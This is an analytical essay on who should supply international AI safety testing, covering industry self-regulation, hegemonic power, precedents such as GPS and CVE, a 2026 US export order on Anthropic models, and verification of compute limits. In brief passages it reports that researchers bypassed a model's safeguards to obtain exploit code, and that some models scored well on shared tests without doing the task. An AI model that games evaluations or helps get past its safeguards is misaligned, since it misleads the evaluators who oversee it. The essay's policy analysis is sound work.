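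Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it would be a difficult basis for a treaty between companies. The result depends on the text, so figures from developers that use different texts are not comparable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that comparisons between developers are hard, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much better at hacking. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but it calculates them on internal code that outsiders cannot check, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

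### Self-interest, antitrust and access

Critics of these plans doubt that companies can write rules for a race they are trying to win. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic has since sold the shares, in the largest such sale in history. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can afford fixed costs that would crush small ones. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would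 spend 10 per cent.

One reply is that rules for frontier models would exempt the start-up, but SAFA would set the threshold, and its founders would gain if it were just low enough to cover a competitor. Exempting small models is also risky because users can download some of them and remove their safeguards. A better reply is that Amodei is asking for a law that would bind his own company and let the government block its models. That is harder to explain as a plan for the industry to regulate itself, though a strict law could still favour the companies that can most easily comply with it.

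A second difficulty is American antitrust law, which is generally hostile to agreements between competitors that limit what they sell. An agreement on how to test a model for cyberattacks is probably easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models or cap their abilities. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could legislate to provide that support, as it did for the self-regulation of brokers. The companies may have launched SAFA sooner by giving up on a partnership with the government, but they also lost a possible source of legal protection for its more ambitious rules.

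The last objection is that developers control the evaluators' access. A developer can choose friendly evaluators, limit what they see or ask them to leave, so an evaluator that depends on its invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. The names under discussion for SAFA show how close these relationships could become. If Barnes became its scientific adviser, the head of METR would be advising a body that Anthropic helped to found and that certifies METR's competitors, while METR might have staff working inside Anthropic.

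Certification could help if SAFA assigned auditors to developers instead of letting each company choose its own, but nobody has announced such a rule. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors over a critical report, because the law gives them the right to be there. Anthropic's evaluators have no such right unless Congress passes the law Amodei wants. Even with that law, they would answer to an American authority, which might not tell Malta what they found.

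## The case that a leader would exploit the role or abandon it

Some critics would not trust any leading government or company with safety testing, because they expect it to exploit the countries that depend on it or to stop providing the service. A leader's skill at testing does not prevent exploitation and may make it easier, because a country that can get excellent tests from abroad has less reason to keep its own testers.

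### Coercive hegemony

Kindleberger's stabiliser carried more than its share of the burden, but in the coercive version of the theory, the leader makes others carry it. Snidal compared such a leader to a government that provides public goods and taxes people to pay for them. Weaker states pay because they cannot refuse. Snidal thought they might even accept the leader as legitimate if they gained more than they paid.

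In the earlier example, a testing programme costs 100 a year and is worth 20 to each of nine smaller states. If the leader charges each of them 15, it collects 135 and makes a profit, but each smaller state is still 5 better off than without the programme. The charge also solves the free-rider problem, which persuasion might not have done.

Suppose the leader then raises the charge to 30. Each state now loses 10 a year, and one that still had its own testers would leave. But a state that had dismissed its testers and written the leader's reports into its purchasing rules might have to spend 40 to leave. The state would need four years to recover that sum, so ministers who face an election in two years might put up with the charge.

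A leader could exploit the role without charging for its help. The United States, for example, could offer to test models in Maltese on condition that Malta bought American models or backed American proposals in standards bodies. The test results could still be accurate, so an audit of the tests would not uncover these conditions.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) describes a less obvious form of exploitation. International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to spy on others (the "panopticon effect") or to shut them out (the "chokepoint effect").

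Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for terrorist financing. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU required SWIFT to disconnect a number of Iranian banks. The banks that set up SWIFT in the 1970s wanted a faster alternative to telex, and it became useful as a weapon later, once almost every bank depended on it.

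A testing centre that served many countries could become a similar hub. To test the chatbot in a Maltese benefits office, the centre's staff would need to know how the office uses it and where its safeguards fail. The centre's home government could tell its intelligence agencies about an unfixed flaw before it warned Malta. The agencies would be interested in such flaws. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

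Publishing a test method gives the publisher much less of this power, because anyone can download the method and use it without telling the publisher, who cannot take it back. A country therefore risks more by sending its systems abroad for testing than by using foreign test questions.

### The Kindleberger trap

The political scientist Joseph Nye gave the fear of withdrawal its usual name in *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017). Nye worried that a rising China might enjoy the benefits of the international order but fail to supply global public goods, as the United States had failed to do in the 1930s. He also shared other commentators' fear that China would become strong enough to start a war with the United States. He did not think China would inevitably free-ride, since it already contributed to UN peacekeeping and to work on epidemics and climate change.

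Nye's trap occurs only if the old leader stops providing public goods and the new one does not start. In AI testing, the old leader's withdrawal alone could hurt countries such as Malta. China has no access to unreleased American models, so it could not take over the American centre's testing of them even if it wanted to.

A leader may also withdraw even if its power has not declined. A new government might have other priorities, or an official might cut a small programme without knowing who uses it. Countries that had relied on it and closed their own testing teams could then be worse off than if the programme had never existed.

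Protection against exploitation does little to prevent withdrawal. A treaty that capped the leader's charges, for instance, would give it another reason to withdraw. A leader whose own agencies depend on the service is less likely to abandon it but can still use it to spy.

### Ikenberry's reply

G. John Ikenberry, another political scientist, argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a leader can reassure weaker states by accepting institutions that limit how it uses its power. He studied the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. After such a war, weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. If the winner accepts limits, they have less reason to resist it. In return, it spends less on enforcement and gets rules that may still favour it after its power declines.

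An example with invented numbers shows when a leader benefits more from restraint. Suppose a leader gains 150 a year from running an honest testing service. It could gain 200 a year for two years by exploiting the service, but the other countries would then build their own, and its gain would fall to 60 a year.

| Years the leader looks ahead | Total gain from restraint | Total gain from exploitation |
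|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 400 |
| 3 | 450 | 460 |
| 4 | 600 | 520 |
| 5 | 750 | 580 |

Restraint is the better choice only if the leader looks at least four years ahead. That is a full presidential term, so a president halfway through one might not choose it. Ikenberry's answer is to use institutions that are difficult to abandon, so that a promise of restraint outlasts the president who made it.

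Ikenberry thought democracies were better at making credible promises, because foreign governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials. But elections regularly bring in people who opposed the original promise, and institutions can fail to constrain even a democratic leader. In August 1971, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which had been the basis of the Bretton Woods system, without consulting the International Monetary Fund. The fund survived, as Ikenberry would expect, but the United States had broken the promise that mattered most to holders of dollars.

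A promise is easier to believe if outsiders can tell when the leader breaks it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts EU and American rules on access to AI models. The EU's AI Act sets out publicly when the AI Office may demand information or evaluate a model. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers for a voluntary preview of certain models before anyone else sees them, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified. Malta could therefore notice if the AI Office exceeded its powers, but could not tell whether American officials had followed their threshold.

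A promise's reliability also depends on its form. A president can cancel an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. The most reliable promises are those the leader cannot reverse. If an American centre gives its testing software to Singapore and trains people there to run it, a later American government cannot undo that. Sharing an unreleased model this way is much harder, because the developer would have to send a copy abroad.

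Three older services show how often leaders have exploited or abandoned countries that relied on them, and what those countries could do about it. All three are American, so they are better evidence about the United States than about hegemons in general.

### The Global Positioning System

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver calculate its position and the exact time. In 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace. President Reagan then promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS for free once it was ready. The system became fully operational in 1995, and ships, airlines, surveyors, telephone networks and banks worldwide came to rely on it.

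From 1990, the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, so a ship could use it to find a harbour but not to steer through the entrance. The military switched the errors off during the 1991 Gulf War because many American soldiers were carrying civilian receivers, and switched them on again afterwards.

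Users found a way to correct the errors. A ground station at a known position can compare that position with the one GPS gives, and broadcast the difference. If GPS puts the station 60 metres too far north, a nearby ship can move its own reading 60 metres south. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations to correct errors that another part of the American government had added.

President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian accuracy immediately improved roughly tenfold. In 2007, the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. This illustrates the binding Ikenberry had in mind, because a future president cannot switch on a feature the satellites lack, though the United States can still jam the signal in a particular region.

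The EU approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002, partly to avoid depending on a foreign military. American officials had opposed the project, but in 2004 the two sides agreed to make their systems compatible. Galileo began its first services in December 2016. Russia already had GLONASS, and China's BeiDou achieved global coverage in 2020. Many phones now use several systems at once. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, its users could fall back on GPS.

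GPS is an encouraging precedent in that the United States has provided it free for decades. But its armed forces need the satellites anyway, and additional civilian users cost almost nothing. GPS receivers also only pick up signals, so the operator does not learn who uses the system. A centre that tested AI models for other countries would have to pay for each new test, and it would learn a good deal about its clients.

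### The Boeing 737 MAX

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American aircraft, regulators elsewhere usually save a great deal of effort by examining only selected parts of the FAA's work before they let their own airlines fly the plane. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European regulator accepted it within weeks.

The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

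The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the agency's engineers did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The public learned of the estimate a year later.

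Other countries stopped relying on the FAA within days of the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European regulator followed on 12 March, while the FAA still insisted it had no reason to act. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. The European regulator then did its own test flights and review, which covered flight controls beyond the faulty software. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Passenger flights in China did not resume until January 2023, though trade tensions may have contributed to that delay.

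The FAA's certificate was less reliable than other regulators had assumed, and the agency's closeness to a major American exporter helps to explain why. The FAA neither threatened anyone nor withdrew its service. A country that relies on a leader's AI tests could also find them less reliable than it had assumed, even if the leader means well.

The episode also shows the value of keeping some expertise at home. The European regulator could reject the FAA's judgement within two days because it already had engineers and the legal power to ground aircraft. It acts for every EU member, so Malta had this protection without a large aviation regulator of its own.

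### The catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Without it, two companies could use different names for the same flaw, and a hospital might not realise that one company's warning and the other's fix were for the same problem. The American non-profit MITRE launched the catalogue in 1999 and runs it with US government funding. Software makers, security teams and governments worldwide rely on it, and it gained about 40,000 entries in 2024.

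On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its government contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency extended the contract by eleven months just before the deadline. The catalogue kept running, but its users around the world learned that it depended on one contract.

An earlier warning came in February 2024, when NIST, which houses the American AI testing centre, sharply cut back its work on a related database that adds details such as each flaw's severity. Thousands of entries piled up without analysis.

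The near-failure fits Olson's theory poorly. American companies and agencies are among the catalogue's heaviest users, so the United States almost certainly gains far more from it than it costs. By Olson's reasoning, the country should be willing to pay for it alone. But the people who decide on a contract may not count the benefits to the rest of their own country, let alone to other countries. A leader's national interest in a testing service therefore protects the service less than a budget line that several agencies would defend.

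Alternatives appeared quickly. On 16 April, members of the catalogue's board announced a non-profit foundation that could eventually take it over and find other donors. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre introduced a system that lets several organisations issue numbers independently. The EU opened its own database on 13 May, but it had been preparing it since a 2022 law required one.

Anyone can copy the catalogue's old entries, so the risk was losing agreement on how to number new ones. If several catalogues number flaws differently, the hospital may again have to work out whether two warnings describe the same flaw. Shared AI tests would have the same weakness, because countries could keep an abandoned set of questions but would still need someone to update it and get others to accept the changes.

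The cases show how much the timing depends on preparation. Galileo took nearly fifteen years from approval to first services because Europe had to build and launch the satellites. The EU's database took four weeks because most of the work was already under way.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

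The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

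The controls lasted 18 days. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order cut off America's allies without denying America's rivals the ability to produce such code.

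Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extremely strong. Other officials made the decision, so a foreign government could have trusted the centre's technical judgement completely and still lost access to the model.

Allies had no special protection. According to Chatham House, the EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, and lost it days after Anthropic offered it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The British government asked for an exemption, but an anonymous source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain did not regain access before the controls ended.

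This is fairly close to Farrell and Newman's chokepoint, since the US government used its authority over one company to shut out users everywhere. It is a poor example of coercive hegemony, because the government does not appear to have demanded anything from its allies in exchange for access. It did get commitments from Anthropic. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for government tests, and its threat reports before publication. These promises should help the American centre test models better, but they also give the US government more information that other countries lack, which is the start of a panopticon.

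Foreign evaluators could still read published reports and use published tools, so the United States did not abandon a testing service. But they could not run new tests on Fable 5, and the order's wording also covered any foreign specialist who worked for an evaluator inside the United States. Chatham House argued that such restrictions weaken the shared evidence that governments would need in a global crisis.

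The practical harm was probably small because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Malta's ChatGPT scheme was unaffected because it uses another company's model. A similar order against a model that public services had used for a year would do much more damage, though June's events give only a rough idea of how much.

A quarrel between the government and Anthropic, which the Department of War had earlier labelled a risk to its supply chain, may also have contributed to the order. But the government put pressure on OpenAI as well. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Department of Commerce can still withdraw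 access when it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

Clearer rules could make another sudden order less likely. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the US government published the score at which it would restrict a model, allies could at least see whether it followed its own rule. For now the draft commits only the companies, so it does not bind the government in Ikenberry's sense.

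European researchers disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with Mythos or Fable. He preferred to secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The threats would matter more than the contracts, because a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in Europe in June. The company had to obey the US government whatever it had promised its customers.

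## Which safety goods one supplier can provide for everyone

The June order stopped foreign evaluators from testing Fable 5 but let them keep their testing software. A country can therefore depend heavily on a leader for one service and hardly at all for another. Much of the difference comes from whether one supplier's effort can replace everyone else's.

### Three ways to combine efforts

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of a group's individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, the largest single contribution sets the level for everyone, as when many people search for a cure and one success is enough. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.

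Suppose five actors put 9, 4, 4, 3 and 1 units of effort into a safety good (the numbers are invented), and someone then has three more units to add.

| | Best shot | Sum | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original efforts | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Leader adds three units | 12 | 24 | 1 |
| Weakest actor gets three units | 9 | 24 | 3 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the leader's extra effort achieves nothing. Helping the weakest actor raises the level to 3, not 4, because the actor with an effort of 3 is now the weakest. One more unit for that actor would bring the level to 4. Four actors would then be at 4, so raising the level again would take four units. Helping the weakest therefore takes little effort at first but soon takes much more.

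The rules also change how much each actor wants to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that free riding does more damage to best-shot goods than to ordinary ones, and much less to weakest-link goods. Suppose five equal actors each gain 4 when the level of a good rises by one, and a unit of effort costs 6. Under the best-shot rule, one actor could create benefits of 20 by spending 6, but nobody will do so because their own gain is only 4. Under the weakest-link rule, all five would have to add a unit, which would cost 30 in total, so the group is better off not contributing. If effort cost only 3, each would gain by contributing along with the others, and anyone who didn't contribute would lose the benefit too.

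Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for these predictions in experiments. But governments are much less equal than the actors in this example, and a poor country may be unable to afford an effort even if its benefits would exceed its cost.

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies the three rules to global problems. One successful effort could deflect an asteroid, but eradicating polio takes every country, and slowing climate change takes the combined effort of many. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in Resources, uses smallpox to illustrate the weakest link. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, smallpox might still exist.

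The same article argues confidently that somebody would pay to deflect an asteroid, because a single country would gain enough to do it alone, as in Olson's privileged group. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, is less confident, because leaders would still prefer that another country pay if it could afford to. Even though a best-shot good needs only one supplier, a country able to provide it may therefore wait for another to act.

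### Test methods and open tools

Testing software is close to a best-shot good, since everyone can use the best version and a worse one adds little. UK AISI and Meridian Labs develop Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. According to UK AISI's *Inspect* page, it comes with more than 200 ready-made tests.

Specialist evaluators use Inspect. Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, but it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives avoiding duplicated work as one reason. In a statement that UK AISI published, METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and says it has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. The Network used Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean platform, in its first joint test, and its July 2026 guidance directs evaluators to both.

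Some staff at the American government's testing centre also use the shared tests. In September 2025, two of them and six people from UK AISI sent detailed comments on Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for the framework, according to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*. Britain has few frontier developers, yet it supplies a tool to testers in the United States, which has the most. This counts against the view that only a dominant state can supply shared safety infrastructure. To supply software, a state needs good engineers and steady funding more than power over others.

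The comments also showed the limits of reuse. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a tool was set up badly or a model had found a way to score well without doing the task. Users who did not trust the tests ran their own quality checks, repeating work that sharing was supposed to save. Manifund is a funding platform, so the project had a reason to stress these faults, but a silent failure is serious even if it is rare. If everyone copies the same faulty test, they all get the same wrong answer, and their agreement makes it look more reliable.

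A second, independent tool is therefore worth having even if it is slightly worse. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, analysed "better-shot" goods, for which the largest contribution counts most but the others still count. Testing software fits this description better than it fits the pure best-shot rule.

Apollo, METR and the government institutes all employ people who can find and repair a broken test, so their use of Inspect doesn't show that a small ministry could use it too.

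### Testing time

Total testing time is the sum of the time each actor's evaluators spend. A day's work in Singapore adds as much as a day's work in Washington, provided the quality is equal and the two teams don't just repeat each other's tests. In the five-actor example, the leader supplies 9 of the 21 units, so the other four together do more than half the work.

Goods supplied in small increments are easy to neglect. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett observed that countries usually find them harder to supply than goods that either exist or don't. A vaccine either exists or doesn't, and so does a working piece of test software. A testing programme is supplied in increments, so it can lose ten hours a month for years before anyone notices.

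Automation could make testing time more like a best-shot good, because once someone has written an automated test, others can repeat it for little more than the price of computing power. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a program can count how many phishing requests a model refuses, but judging whether a vague answer in Maltese would still help a fraudster is harder to automate.

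### Model security and incident warnings

Keeping a dangerous model secure is close to a weakest-link good, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. If four data centres guard their copies perfectly and a fifth does not, the model is about as secure as the fifth centre.

Only the security of those who hold such models matters, however. Malta has no frontier model to lose, so its security makes no difference. A leader can also reduce the number of holders by sending out fewer copies. This gives it a legitimate reason to refuse a foreign institute a copy of an unreleased model, though the reason is weaker if the institute asks only to query the model remotely. If one developer is far ahead, it may be the only holder of a particular dangerous capability, and then only its own security matters until others catch up. Security can no longer protect a model once its developer has released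 the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

When several rivals hold similar models, the leader does more good by helping the least secure of them than by improving its own security. It might not want to, since the least secure could be a Chinese competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests common technical standards for protecting model weights, with each developer keeping its own security measures confidential. Countries have already cooperated in this way on cryptography standards.

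Warnings about incidents have a similar weakness. In the task force's chapter, Barrett describes how the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS secret, and how it spread around the world within weeks. China had no legal duty to report SARS, because the international rules of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Perfect reporting by every other country would not have revealed those first cases. An agreement on AI incidents that listed only known dangers would have the same gap, and a leader could not fill it by reporting its own incidents more thoroughly.

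Blomquist and colleagues infer from the weakest-link rule that every place where people develop or deploy AI needs basic safety skills and monitoring. This is sensible for incident reports, since incidents can start anywhere people use a model. But it would spread the money too thinly if applied to securing the most capable models.

### Standards as coordination goods

A standard is a coordination good, meaning its value to each user depends on how many others use it. Barrett's example is international time. A clock that follows a different system from everyone else's is not much use for catching a plane, even if that system is better.

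Suppose ten countries are considering a common format for test reports. Switching costs each country 9, and a country that switches saves 2 for every other country that uses the format. A country that switches alone saves nothing, so the difficulty is getting the first five to switch. After that, each remaining country would save at least 10 by switching, which is more than the cost. If all ten adopt the format, each comes out 9 ahead. Barrett pointed out that an agreement of this kind needs no enforcement once enough countries have joined.

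A leader can make this much easier. If the leading state tests most of the important models, sharing a format with it might save each country 6 instead of 2. A country would then switch once the leader and two others had, because it would save 10. The leader's advantage comes from the number of reports it produces, so its format need not be the best one.

The same arithmetic makes a bad standard hard to leave. Once all ten countries have joined, one that went back to its own format would lose savings of 22. This gives whoever wrote the standard some power over the rest. Bucknall and colleagues describe an example from telecommunications. World trade rules require countries to use international standards in place of their own, to prevent favouritism. They write that Chinese actors promoted standards that suit Chinese interests in a UN agency, then used the trade rules as cover to enforce those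 standards on foreign companies. They consider such misuse an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well. But the American testing centre's mandate to secure US dominance of international standards suggests that the US has similar ambitions.

American guidance has already spread to some extent. The Network's July document builds mainly on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidelines for automated evaluations, and takes from it three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The members also drew on work from Singapore, METR and the research organisation RAND, and they used the term "capability elicitation" instead of NIST's "performance optimisation".

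In this case a leader wrote the first draft and a group revised it into a text that ten members could agree on. The document shows that officials found NIST's draft useful, but not that evaluators follow it. NIST has since published AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluations, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release. If institutes outside the United States began reporting their results as AI 800-3 recommends, that would be better evidence of adoption than a citation.

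### Safety knowledge that also improves models

A leading AI actor may be the best at some kind of safety work and still not share it. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety work often needs advanced AI and can also produce it.

Capability elicitation, which means getting the best performance possible out of a model, is a good example. Evaluators need it to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". The phrase helped evaluators, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. If a leader publishes a similar discovery, it will help evaluators everywhere find dangerous abilities, but it will also improve competitors' models.

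The leader in the five-actor example might therefore keep its effort of 9 to itself, leaving everyone else with a best shot of 4. A country that judged the leader by the quality of its internal work would expect more than twice as much as it would get.

Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that a leader can share without making anyone's models more capable, such as incident response plans, tools that detect harmful content, and shutdown mechanisms. They consider research on alignment and reliability much harder to separate from capability. Bucknall and colleagues reach a broadly similar view of cooperation between rivals. They expect shared protocols to be relatively easy and joint work on evaluations to be harder, although they think sharing a general framework such as Inspect probably reveals nothing sensitive. These are expert judgements about what might leak, and nobody has measured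 how much a rival has gained from shared safety research.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A leading AI actor might share a shutdown mechanism for the same reasons.

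The AI Security Institute reports that the Canadian institute in the Network recommends publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous data and ways of breaking a model's safeguards. Outsiders can then judge whether the test was sensible, but they cannot repeat it in full. For the most sensitive tests, a country therefore has to trust the tester or belong to the group that sees the details.

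### Languages and laws

A leader paying alone would have little reason to add tests in Maltese, and Barrett found the same pattern in vaccines. The United States gained more from a polio vaccine than the vaccine cost to develop, so it could pay for it alone. Tropical diseases hardly affect rich countries, so research on them depends on aid or on the affected countries acting together. In 2000, 10 per cent of the world's research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people.

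Even a willing leader might struggle to supply good multilingual tests, because these need people who know the language and culture well, and a foreign supplier may not employ any. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the Network's tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

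Differences between countries' laws cause another problem. Anomaly criticised Barrett for treating matters such as a ban on therapeutic cloning as global public goods, and argued that the idea works best for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their morals. Almost every government wants models to refuse to help make a biological weapon, so one good test of that could serve them all. But governments disagree about gambling, political speech and insults to religion, and a foreign supplier testing models on these subjects would probably apply its own country's rules.

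The local part of the work can be fairly small, however. A tester in Malta could use Inspect unchanged, write a few hundred realistic phishing requests in Maltese, and ask local fraud investigators to judge the answers. The French institute in the Network advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision that a test will inform, and to run light tests before deciding whether to do more. Malta could also seek help from the EU's AI Office, which has more reason than the US government to care about Maltese because Maltese is an official EU language. Barrett expected countries to supply a public good more easily when fewer of them share it, so a regional supplier has an advantage over a global one.

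### Which supplier suits which service

The five positions on who should supply shared safety infrastructure look stronger or weaker depending on the service.

| Service | How efforts combine | Supplier favoured | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tools and general test methods | Better shot | Any state, developer or group that makes good ones, plus an independent alternative | Frequent hidden errors, or many users who cannot run the tools |
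| Methods that also improve models | Best shot, if the leader shares | A leader and its close partners | Leaders regularly publishing their best elicitation methods |
| Testing time | Sum | A small group that divides the work | Automated tests that match human judgement |
| Standards | Coordination | A leader or small group to start them, a wider body to agree on terms | Wide adoption without the leader, or terms that favour its companies |
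| Security of dangerous models | Weakest link | Everyone who holds one, including rivals | A single developer with a long lead |
| Tests for local languages and laws | Little overlap between countries | National or regional bodies | Foreign tests that reliably predict local results |

The case for relying on one leading state is stronger for starting a standard than for writing software, which Britain has done well without being dominant. Distrust of the leader is a weak reason to refuse open tools, because the supplier cannot take them back, but a much stronger reason to be cautious about tests whose details the leader keeps secret.

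An international body has its clearest advantage over a small group of friendly states in providing weakest-link goods, because the small group would leave out some of the countries on which those goods depend. But for model security, the body would need the United States and China as members, even if every other country joined.

The evidence is strongest for tools, because evaluators announce which software they use and complain when it fails. It is much weaker for model security, because a developer may not notice that someone has taken a copy of its model, and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

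## Whether a leader can verify its rivals

A developer that invites a government institute to test its model usually wants the test to work, so it restores access when something breaks and has little reason to substitute a different model. But a rival state may have good reason to cheat. If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used in any training run, each could gain by secretly training a larger model, and each would suspect the other of doing so.

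Inspections could also reveal a developer's technology to its rivals. An American team that checked a Chinese training run might learn how the developer gets so much out of its chips, and Chinese inspectors might learn even more in the United States. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that this much openness could speed up the race by passing technology between the competitors. Ideally, they would have a neutral inspector report only whether each side had complied, but they think the major powers would find it extremely difficult to agree on one.

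### The verification chain

To check compliance with a limit on training, the two countries would have to list their chips and data centres, confirm the lists, find out what the chips had been used for, and investigate anything suspicious. A leader could do only some of this without its rival's permission.

| Step | What a leader can do alone | What needs the rival's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centres | List its own, and the chips its companies have exported | A full list of the rival's |
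| Confirm the declarations | Study satellite images, trade records and intelligence | Counting chips inside buildings, visiting chip factories |
| Check what the chips did | Very little, short of spying | Monitoring devices, training records, repeating part of the training |
| Resolve doubts | Demand an explanation, threaten penalties | Inspecting the site, interviewing staff |

American sales records used to be a fairly good guide to China's advanced chips, but they are becoming less complete. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions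 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying China is "probably many years behind" in chips, but American sales records don't include the chips China makes itself.

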